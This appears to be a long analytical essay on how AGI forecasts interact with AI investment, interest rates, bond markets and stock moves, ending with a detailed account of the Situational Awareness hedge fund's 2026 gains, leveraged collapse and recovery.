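Several assumptions raise the investment figure: enough compute can automate any task, AI can replace manual workers without robots, and training data never runs out. The planner also counts every benefit to society, whereas a company counts only its own profit. For example, if competition drives down the price of automated accounting, customers gain, but the company that paid for the chips may not.

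Potlogea and Ho tested some of these assumptions. They first had the AI developers in the model undervalue research whose benefits spill over to others, which barely changed investment in 2025. They then added uncertainty, with an even chance that AI could do all tasks or no more than 30% of them. Investment fell only to about 15% of world output, because a 50% chance of an enormous payoff still justifies enormous investment. The first change applied only to research, so it doesn't show how much a company could earn from the chips themselves.

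Potlogea and Ho take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This is hard to accept, because the same default settings predict 23% world growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The investment pays off in the model only because of growth like that, so reasons to reject the growth figure are also reasons to distrust the $25 trillion. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, by empiricrafting, reports that the hosts of a podcast on the economics of AI were astonished by the growth forecast. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, objected more specifically that ρ stays fixed, although the ways people and AI work together will probably change as AI improves.

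GATE is more useful as a description of how expectations can drive spending. Its planner spends huge sums before AI produces much, only because of what AI should produce later. In the version with uncertainty, the planner also learns from each increase in compute how many more tasks AI can do, then revises the plan. Higher spending brings that information sooner, but it doesn't change how much compute automation needs.

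### How a forecast can help itself come true

A forecast that extrapolates growth in computing power assumes that someone will pay for that growth. If investors believe the forecast, they put more money into AI companies, which buy more chips, and the trend continues. The forecast then looks more reliable, which may attract more money. This feedback, called reflexivity, affects when AGI arrives, though it can't change how capable a system must be to count as AGI.

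To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose AGI needs three more orders of magnitude of effective compute, better algorithms add half an order of magnitude a year, and chips deliver 35% more computation per dollar each year, as Aschenbrenner assumed.

| Annual growth in spending | Growth in computation per year | Time until AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold, as Aschenbrenner's trend needs | 3.1-fold | 3.0 years |
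| 84%, as in the latest quarter | 2.5-fold | 3.4 years |
| 37%, roughly what $1 trillion in 2027 would mean | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| None | 1.35-fold | 4.8 years |

If belief in the forecasts keeps spending growing on Aschenbrenner's trend, AGI arrives less than two years earlier than it would if spending didn't grow at all. If AGI is six orders of magnitude away, the difference is about three and a half years. The real effect is probably larger, because less computing power would also mean fewer experiments and slower progress in algorithms.

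Spending is growing too slowly to sustain the trend. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, close to the second row of the table. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* mentions Wall Street forecasts that the four companies could spend over $1 trillion in 2027. That would be only about 37% more than in 2026.

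Developers can keep their largest training runs on the trend for a while by giving them a bigger share of the available chips, but only until that share reaches 100%. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this could sustain fivefold annual growth for another one or two years.

Each dollar also buys less when many companies spend at once. 劉 reports that Meta raised its spending plan in April partly because components had become more expensive, and that a shortage of memory chips had pushed up hardware costs. Some of the growth in capital expenditure therefore pays for higher prices instead of more computation. Beyond some scale, more money may not help much. Erdil and colleagues cite an estimate that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP, roughly a thousand to a million times the compute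 used to train GPT-4.

### Moore's Law and the 100-day internet

Moore's Law began as an extrapolation, and the chip industry later turned it into a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore extended a short series of measurements to predict that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years.

The chip industry's roadmaps helped sustain the trend Moore predicted because no company could make a better chip alone. A factory needed new printing machines, purer materials and new design software at the same time, and each supplier risked losing money if it was ready before the others. The roadmaps reduced that risk by giving suppliers a shared date to aim for. They also added to companies' fear of falling behind, which Moore had in mind when he called his prediction self-fulfilling.

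The telecom industry had a much worse experience with a forecast in the late 1990s. Executives, analysts and the US Commerce Department repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Much of the claim's authority came from UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by WorldCom. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman, then at AT&T Labs, checked the claim and estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year. Traffic had grown at roughly the claimed rate in 1995 and 1996, but people kept repeating the figure after growth had slowed.

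Doubling every 100 days for three years multiplies traffic by about 2,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by eight. A network built for the first rate would have about 250 times the capacity needed for the second. Telecom companies laid far more fiber than they could use, and many went bankrupt after 2000, including WorldCom in 2002. Deregulation and cheap capital also encouraged building, but the false trend helped convince investors that traffic would soon fill the cables.

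Belief in the forecast sustained the trend in chips because the forecast was about chipmakers' own products, so they could make it come true by working harder and spending more. It couldn't sustain the trend in telecom, where the forecast was about customers, and laying cable couldn't make people send 250 times as much data.

AI forecasts combine claims about computing power, revenue and technology. Companies can fulfill a forecast of computing power by buying chips. They can influence revenue, but customers decide whether the product is worth paying for. Beliefs don't affect whether a given amount of computation produces AGI. Spending can therefore make the forecast of computing power come true and still leave companies with too many chips.

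AI companies have better evidence of demand than the telecom companies did. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure grew less than fourfold. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue that it hasn't yet recorded. But Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash Now* warns that AI revenue is growing too slowly to justify the investment and that suppliers own shares in their customers. AMD, for instance, has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply it with computing capacity expected to exceed $20 billion. A deal like this can make demand look stronger than it is, because some of the customer's money came from the supplier.

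The warning about revenue doesn't fit Anthropic's recent results, but Anthropic's largest bills are still to come. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion, so revenue must grow by roughly another 50% just to match those payments.

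The risk comes mainly from ordering capacity early. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A company that expects demand to double every six months will order eight times its current capacity to be ready in 18 months. If demand doubles every nine months instead, the company needs only four times as much, and half the capacity has no customers. That error is far smaller than the telecom industry's, but idle AI servers lose value quickly, whereas much of the unused fiber was still useful years later, when traffic had caught up.

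### Can the spending confirm the forecasts?

Investment on this scale suggests confidence among people with money at stake. Sarma and colleagues call it an implicit forecast and compare it with the funding for Cyc, a knowledge base that was the most ambitious AI project of the 1980s and received about $500 million over a decade. The four companies now spend that much about every six hours.

But their spending would be strong evidence for AGI only if they would spend much less without expecting it. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance. They think the companies would be 90% likely to spend this much if AGI were that close, and 80% likely if it were not, because customers want more computing power anyway. Learning about the spending should raise their estimate only to about 33%. According to Sarma and colleagues, the amount also partly reflects how rich the companies are, because a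 few companies hold a great deal of capital and have few comparably attractive places to invest it.

When a company spends because it accepts a forecast of AGI, treating the spending as further support for the forecast counts the same evidence twice. The same is true if forecasters and executives both rely on scaling laws and test scores. The spending would be stronger evidence if executives had private information, such as results from unreleased models. AI developers do have such information, but they also need outside money, so their public explanations for the spending are partly sales pitches.

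### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also keep itself from coming true. If a warning about AGI persuades governments or companies to slow down, the computing power arrives later and the predicted date passes without AGI. In the table above, holding spending flat delays AGI by almost two years. Fitzgerald expects a trillion dollars of capital expenditure in 2027 unless there is "some serious 'pacing' of the AI market," a reference to proposals from AI companies.

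An optimistic forecast can also defeat itself by encouraging companies to build so much that prices fall, lenders withdraw and investment collapses, as happened after the telecom boom. The Daily Upside reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's puts the combined direct debt of the four largest spenders plus Oracle and CoreWeave at about $460 billion. Moody's warned that these companies' plans could threaten their credit quality. If they had to cut spending sharply, computing would grow more slowly than the forecasts assume.

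A missed date is hard to interpret. AGI might fail to arrive in 2027 because the forecaster misjudged the technology, because a warning persuaded people to slow development, or because an investment boom ended. The AI Futures Project partly avoids this ambiguity by stating that its dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI development. A delay caused by a successful warning therefore wouldn't count against its forecast, but a delay caused by a collapse in investment would, since nobody would have chosen it.

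## Do financial markets believe the forecasts?

Spending on data centers is only weak evidence that companies expect AGI. Government bond prices may be better evidence of what investors expect. A government bond pays the same whether or not any AI company succeeds, but its price depends on how much people want to save. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them very rich soon or to kill them.

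The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 forum post that a credible forecast of transformative AI should raise long-term interest rates, whether people expect it to go well or badly. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). In both cases people save less, so borrowers have to offer a higher return to attract savings.

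### How high should interest rates be?

Economists call the simplest version of this link the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, the interest rate is 3% when growth is 2%, 11% when growth is 10%, and 31% when growth is 30%, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative. A risk of extinction acts like extra impatience, so a 5% risk each year adds about five percentage points to the interest rate.

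These rates apply only if people are sure what will happen. The table keeps the same ρ and γ and shows the yearly real return, or yield, that a ten-year bond would have to offer if investors saw some chance of explosive growth or extinction.

| Probability | Growth jumps from 2% to 30% after five years | Extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
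| 100% | 17.0% | No yield is high enough |

A 20% chance of a boom adds only 1.6 percentage points to interest rates, while certainty adds 14. People made rich by a boom would have little need for a bond's payment, so the bond's price depends mostly on how much people would value the payment without a boom. A moderate belief in AGI is therefore harder to detect in interest rates than the Ramsey rule alone suggests.

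A 50% chance of transformative AI should still raise real interest rates noticeably. At the end of 2022, ten-year inflation-linked bonds yielded 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in Britain. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were also low. They thought either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

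If investors are wrong, someone who knows better could profit by betting that rates will rise, and enough such bets would correct the error. But that person might wait years for the profit and would have to survive any losses in the meantime, like those that Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, suffered in July 2026.

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond prices. Chow and colleagues point out that AI with the wrong goals could make every share worthless, that a government might seize the profits of a successful AI company, and that the company that succeeds might not be listed. Faster growth also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount future profits. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend. With γ at 2 and ρ at 1%, that is 33 times the dividend when growth is 2%, but nine times when growth is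 10%. Shares in the companies that profit most from AI could still rise, but a rise in Nvidia's share price doesn't show when investors expect AGI.

### Does faster growth really raise interest rates?

Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about half a point. At that average, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise rates by about four points, rather than the eight implied by a one-for-one link. Klein adds in the newsletter The Overshoot that real rates rose during the 1990s productivity boom.

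Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in interest rates, so the relationship is loose. Nobody has observed how rates respond to 10% growth in a rich country, let alone 30%. The evidence on extinction is even less direct. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die soon, but the people in Malawi did not expect everyone else to die as well.

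*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that "economic growth" covers more than one thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related exception, which is that if growth brings desirable new products, extra money may remain valuable no matter how rich people become. For example, someone who expects a cure for aging to go on sale in 2035 has a good reason to save for it.

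Uncertainty also pulls rates down, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If growth follows a bell curve with variance V, the rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V

With γ at 3 and a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the new term lowers the interest rate by 4.5 points. Wachter and Wachter use a more elaborate model to infer expected growth from technology companies' spending on AI. Their estimate is long-term growth of about 7% a year, but with so much risk that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point. Low rates may therefore mean that investors expect a boom but are very unsure about it.

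Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the economist Caleb Maresca's summary of his model, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to over 20%. In the model, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets. People who depend on wages want safe savings even while the economy booms, because they may become poorer.

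If Maresca is right that AGI can push interest rates either up or down, then low rates are little evidence about when AGI will arrive, and rates alone cannot confirm or refute the forecasts.

### How bonds respond to new AI models

Interest rates change for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked only at the weeks around AI releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, they measured how yields on US government bonds changed from 30 trading days before the release to 30 trading days after, then repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so the periods overlap, and they used a regression to account for this.

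Yields fell, which is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts for good news about growth. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 random sets of dates with the same number in each year. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, they estimated a 4% chance that random dates would show so large a change in the 15-day version. In the 30-day version the chance was 13%, too high to rule out luck.

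The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the 30 model releases and later around the other 13. Bond yields fell mainly around the 17. With the shorter period, the corrected probability of getting such a result by chance was under 1%. This is the closest known connection between a public AGI forecast and the price of a safe asset. But it doesn't show that investors followed Metaculus, since they and its forecasters could both have reacted to the same new model.

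Some of the falls in yields may have had nothing to do with AI. They usually started 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Outside testers sometimes had early access, so the news could have leaked, but a period that long also includes unrelated events. For example, GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping any one date barely changed the result, though dropping certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant.

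Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, criticize the long periods and use three-day ones instead. Across 26 releases up to September 2025, they found that ten-year yields also fell, by about 0.04 percentage points per release. This is less than half the size of the largest average falls that Andrews and Farboodi found.

The natural rate is the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had faded. Four estimates of it rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 and 2021, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points on the days around AI releases. News of better models therefore doesn't seem to explain why interest rates rose, and part of the rise predates ChatGPT.

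Yields also fell around Federal Reserve meetings in the same years, so a fall around news dates isn't unique to AI. Andrews and Farboodi partly answered this objection by using those meetings as comparison dates, and the releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier still stood out for long-term bonds.

### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

When the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", because good news about AI should have pushed yields up if investors expected a boom. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the prices of assets that have no direct connection with AI.

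Their simplest model supports the skeptical answer. With γ at 2, it implies that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. It would be strange if three years of better AI had convinced investors to expect such a slowdown. Alternatively, each release would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider the model's assumptions implausible and discuss several alternatives.

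One explanation, Maresca's, is that bond buyers expect to lose from AI. Another is that AI mainly enriches the wealthy, who save much of what they gain and so push yields down. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, found that yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after they released open ones, which anyone can download. That would fit these explanations if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

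In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, published in The Two Cents, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that growth would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer. If they were right, the cost of insuring against a US default should have fallen when new models came out, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern. PIMCO, which sells bond funds and so has a commercial interest in forecasts of lower interest rates, favors an explanation that combines safer government finances with extra saving out of caution. It expects AI to lower rates over the medium term even if growth eventually speeds up.

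Central bankers disagree too. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down inflation and leave room for lower rates.

Both studies also end before 2026, when forecasters reacted to signs that AI was speeding up its own development. By September 2026, yields around the world had reached their highest levels in years. An AI boom could explain the rise, but government borrowing and inflation can also raise yields, and neither study can separate these causes for 2026.

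### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the memo, AI agents replace office workers, companies spend the saved wages on more AI, and the former employees stop spending and default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index falls 38% (summarized in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

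The next day the Dow Jones index fell more than 800 points, a drop of less than 2%. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that IBM lost 13% and that the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%. DePorre (2026) called the essay the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that the essay, a self-published work of fiction, had "partly caused" the fall.

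Bloomberg's wording fits the evidence better. President Trump was trying to preserve his tariffs after a setback, and financial media spent most of that Monday blaming tariff news, according to TheStreet Pro. Investors were already selling shares in companies that AI might threaten before the essay came out. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 opened almost flat and rose briefly, although the essay had been public since the day before. This is evidence against an immediate panic, but many investors may have first read the essay during the day.

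The essay probably had more effect on which shares fell than on the whole market. Tariffs don't obviously explain why security software did so badly. A stronger test would compare companies the essay named with similar companies it left out.

The story could affect prices even if investors thought it was unlikely, and Citrini said it wasn't a prediction. If the scenario would cut share values by 38%, raising its probability by five percentage points justifies a fall of about 2%. Investors might also have sold because they expected other readers to sell. Neither reaction requires believing that AGI is near.

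Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal that week. It pointed out that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. It also argued that rapid automation would make computing power scarce and expensive, so people would remain cheaper for some tasks, and that the owners of AI would spend or invest their profits, so demand wouldn't disappear. This is a good reply to the claim of an endless downward spiral, but it is weaker against a milder version in which profits rise while wages stagnate for decades, as they did in Britain during the early Industrial Revolution.

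### When AI companies talked about slowing down

The September sell-off has a clearer cause. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, September 12, 2026, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Chip shares fell when markets opened on Monday. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* reports a 6% fall in the main American chip index and 6.7% at ASML. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%. The wider Nasdaq lost only 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

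Investors had other news to react to. Altman had just said that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares that year, which probably explains much of the 11% fall at SoftBank, a major OpenAI shareholder. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Investors were also worried about how much AI companies were borrowing while interest rates were high.

But ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose, according to International Business Times Australia's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*, whereas high interest rates or a general loss of confidence should have hurt most technology companies. These three sell software that better AI might replace, so a slowdown in AI would help them while reducing orders for chips. The case for a causal link is therefore much stronger than in February, although one day of trading isn't enough to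 tell how much of the fall came from Amodei's essay and how much from Altman's announcement.

Investors seem to have treated the essay more as news about chip orders than as a warning of catastrophe. Amodei and Altman run companies that buy a great deal of computing power, so when they discuss the pace of AI, they are partly describing their own plans. A 20% chance of a slowdown that would cut chipmakers' value by 30% is enough to explain a 6% fall. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that he expected no "material slowdown", because existing models would continue to serve customers.

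Official warnings about AI shares don't depend on a date for AGI either. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that share prices looked stretched, particularly for AI-focused technology companies, and that markets were exposed if optimism about AI faded. A later forecast for AGI could disappoint investors, but so could a successful campaign to slow AI down, even if AGI were as close as ever. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, told The Straits Times that a slowdown could also hurt lenders, because AI companies would still owe money on their leases, debts and power contracts.

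## What happened when a forecast became a hedge fund?

Aschenbrenner named his hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, after his essay and used it to bet that investors were underestimating AI. (A hedge fund is a private investment fund that can borrow money and bet on falling prices.) The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, then lost 67% in July and sold much of its portfolio overnight to repay its lenders. It nearly failed even though AI was still improving and many of the essay's technical predictions were coming true.

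### From essay to portfolio

Aschenbrenner announced the fund around the time he published the essay in June 2024. *situational awareness lp* (kiankyars, 2026) reconstructs the fund's history from public filings and puts its first sale to investors on November 1. The fund's backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster with long ties to the safety field, became director of research.

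Reports differ on how much money the fund started with. Barchart's *Billionaire Ken Griffin Just Saved Situational Awareness* (2026) and Syz Group's *the 25 year old who bet on ais infrastructure* (2026) both give $225 million. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a repost of a hostile but detailed article from the financial blog ZeroHedge, says Aschenbrenner's November 2026 letter to investors gives a figure slightly over $100 million. The larger figure may include money that arrived shortly after the launch.

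The essay helped attract investors. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor who put his own money into the fund and became an adviser, told Fortune that he found it "provocative". Another investor asked Aschenbrenner why he hadn't started a venture capital fund, the usual way to bet on new technology. He answered that AGI would affect the economy so much that only the world's most liquid markets were big enough for the bet. On a podcast he said if AGI were priced in tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x."

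Aschenbrenner's opinion also reached people outside the fund. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and AI shares fell, he and Shulman bought. Fortune reports that a major technology fund held off selling after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." The story is secondhand, but it is a rare case of someone apparently naming a forecaster as the reason for an investment decision.

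The fund's first investments followed the essay's claim that electricity would be the tightest limit on AI. At the end of 2024 it held positions in three power producers, two makers of cooling equipment and one chip designer. It later added EQT, a natural gas producer. It also invested in bitcoin miners because they already had large sites with plenty of electricity and could convert them to run AI, according to *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026). By October 2025 it owned 9.4% of one miner, Core Scientific. The fund's largest shareholding at the end of 2025 was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate power.

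American filings don't show some of the fund's best investments. The fund bought SK Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips, at about 180,000 won a share and held it as the price rose to 2.9 million won. It also bought a stake in Anthropic in early 2025, when the company was worth about $60 billion. That stake had risen almost fifteenfold by the time Anthropic went public in November 2026. Aschenbrenner is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive. He told investors that the couple never discuss confidential company information and that his trades in Anthropic shares now need advance approval.

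Other profits had less to do with the essay. In early 2025 the fund held call options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, on about $460 million of Intel stock. The shares rose that summer after the US government and Nvidia invested in the company. Nobody could have predicted either investment by counting orders of magnitude, so the fund's returns are a poor measure of how good the forecast was.

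### How big was it?

Large American investment managers must file a quarterly list, called a 13F, of their US-listed shares and options. The list leaves out foreign shares, private companies, cash, and bets on falling prices made by selling borrowed shares. Managers report each option at the value of the shares it covers. If a share trades at $100 and a call option on it costs $10, the buyer has $10 at stake, but the filing shows $100.

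This made the fund appear to have grown enormously in early 2026. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) reported that the fund's positions had more than doubled in three months, to $13.68 billion. But $8.46 billion of that was put options on chip companies. A put is a right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. Arkolith's *Situational Awareness Partners LP* (2026) counts only $3.9 billion of actual shares, about as much as the fund held in December, so the puts account for the entire increase.

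| Date | Reported size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2024 | $225 million, or a bit over $100 million | Own money |
| January 2026 | Just over $4 billion | Own money |
| Adviser's filing, March 2026 | $9.28 billion | All assets, without subtracting debts |
| End of March 2026 | $13.68 billion | US-listed shares, plus options at the value of the shares they cover |
| Peak, about the start of July 2026 | $45 billion | Disputed |
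| End of July 2026 | About $10 billion | What remained, mostly private investments |

The $45 billion is the hardest figure to interpret. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it capital, while the German investment article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) says it included borrowed money. According to Freedom Bunker's reading of the November letter, the fund's own money grew almost tenfold in six months, to about $40 billion. But if about $10 billion remained after a 67% loss, the fund should have had about $30 billion of its own at the end of June.

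How much investors lost depends on whether the $45 billion included borrowed money. The Free Press' *how to lose 35 billion* (2026) gets its figure by subtracting $10 billion from $45 billion. If part of the $45 billion was the lenders' money, the investors' loss was closer to $20 billion.

### Six months up, one month down

An investor who put $100 into the fund at the start of 2026 had $539 at the end of June. The fund lost 67% in July, which left that investor with $178 and anyone who had invested $100 at the end of June with $33. The first investor was still up 78% for the year, or 80% by the fund's own estimate, but needed the fund to triple to get back to $539.

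The fund had tried to protect itself with short positions, in which an investor borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. At the start of July, for every dollar of its own, the fund had $1.60 of long positions (shares and similar bets on rising prices) and $1 of short positions.

Combining long and short positions limits a fund's losses when all shares fall together. A fund with $100 of its own money, $160 of long positions and $100 of shorts loses only $12 when every share falls by 20%, because it makes $20 on the shorts. But if the long positions fall by 30% while the shorted shares rise by 20%, it loses $48 on the long positions and $20 on the shorts, or about two-thirds of its money.

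That is roughly what happened in July. Investors worried about huge spending on AI infrastructure without clear returns, and chip shares had their worst month since 2002. The fund's put options covered the companies that fell least. It had bet against the memory maker Micron, which fell by about 30%, but it owned SK Hynix and Kioxia, which fell by 55% to 65%. It had also bet against software and outsourcing companies that it expected AI to replace, and many of those rose by 30% to 50%.

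### Why losses forced sales

Leverage is the ratio of a fund's total positions to its own money. Hedgeweek's *When leverage becomes systemic* puts the fund's leverage at close to 400%, and other reports say three or four times. Adding the long and short positions in Aschenbrenner's letter gives 2.6 times. Both the higher and lower figures may be right, because leverage rises when a fund loses money. By July 22 the fund was down 31% for the month. After that loss, the fund in the example above would have $69 of its own money and still hold roughly $240 of positions, so its leverage would be about 3.5 times without any new borrowing.

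A simpler fund, with no short positions, shows why high leverage is dangerous. Suppose it has $100 of its own, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. If prices fall by 17%, the shares are worth $332. The fund still owes $300, so it has $32 left and has lost about two-thirds of its money. Its leverage has risen from four times its own money to more than ten times.

The lenders are now in danger too, because another fall of 10% would leave the shares worth less than the debt. They make a margin call, which is a demand for more collateral after the assets behind a loan lose value. If the fund has no spare cash, it must sell. To get back to fourfold leverage with $32 of its own, it can keep only $128 of shares, so it must sell about $200 worth. In general, if leverage is L and prices fall by a fraction d, a fund that wants to restore its leverage must sell

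L × (L − 1) × d

for each dollar it began with. At twofold leverage the same 17% fall requires the $100 fund to sell only $34 of shares. Doubling leverage from two to four multiplies the forced sale by six.

Sales on that scale push prices down, which causes more losses and more margin calls. Many investors had used the fund's filings to copy its purchases, so they owned the same shares and had reason to sell at the same time. Rivals also worked out what the fund held and sold those shares short, expecting that it would have to sell. In a letter quoted by Sen and Saini (2026), Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability." The comparison fits because in both cases people act on what they expect others to do. Between July 22 and the end of the month the fund lost about half of what it had left.

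On July 24 he was still inviting clients to add money on August 1, according to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026). The following week he tried to raise cash by selling private holdings, including $3.5 billion of the Anthropic stake, but the deal fell through. He then negotiated past midnight with two much larger investment firms, Citadel and Millennium. Before markets opened on July 30, Citadel agreed to buy a large block of the fund's public portfolio at more than 10% below market value.

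Reports describe the block as worth $16 billion, so the discount alone probably cost the fund at least $1.6 billion. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that Citadel took only the part of the portfolio that the fund had financed with borrowed money. The deal closed every short position and let the fund pay off its lenders. The fund kept some public shares and its whole Anthropic stake.

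Shares in the portfolio rose that day, some by 20% or more. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, attributes the rally to the removal of a forced seller. Prices recovered on the news that the fund had stopped selling, so the rally doesn't show that it should have held out for another day. The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* reports that Citadel's main fund rose 5.9%. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who had owned the same shares a few hours before, Citadel could choose when to sell. By late August it had shed more than 80% of the risk, according to Opalesque's *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio, gathering huge profits* (2026).

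### Jane Street and the regulator

The trading firm Jane Street, one of the fund's investors, lost about $15 billion overall in July, only part of it from the fund. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) report in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* that bad bets on Asian shares also contributed. Jane Street said its stake in the fund was flat for the year and still profitable overall. The fund was up 80% for the year, so Jane Street had probably added money after January, when the fund's value was already higher.

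In August the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, sent subpoenas to banks that had worked with the fund. Sen and Shetti report that the SEC sought information on the timing of the trades that triggered margin calls and the fund's communications with its lenders, including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. The fund said it would cooperate. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, note that such an inquiry can end without enforcement and doesn't mean any firm is a target. Aschenbrenner has since told investors that the SEC also asked about July.

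### Back in the market

The fund was buying again within two months. Business Standard (2026) reports that its US-listed holdings on September 30 included a $441 million stake in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing power, and smaller stakes in bitcoin miners. The fund also held call options covering about $1 billion of shares in companies such as Bloom Energy and the cloud provider Nebius.

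Call options increase both gains and losses, as borrowing does, but a buyer who has paid for them in full can't get a margin call. The buyer can lose no more than the price of the option, but often loses all of it. Lenders therefore no longer posed a danger to the fund, but it was still taking large risks. In October SharonAI fell 58% and Nebius 35%. The filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned them.

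On November 24, Aschenbrenner sent investors a 167-page letter. Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* reports that the fund lost 65% in the quarter but gained 88.5% for the year through September. This implies that it made about 6% in August and September combined. Aschenbrenner promised to accept volatility but never again risk the fund's existence. According to Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*, Aschenbrenner was also hiring a chief risk officer and might eventually borrow and sell short again, though less than before.

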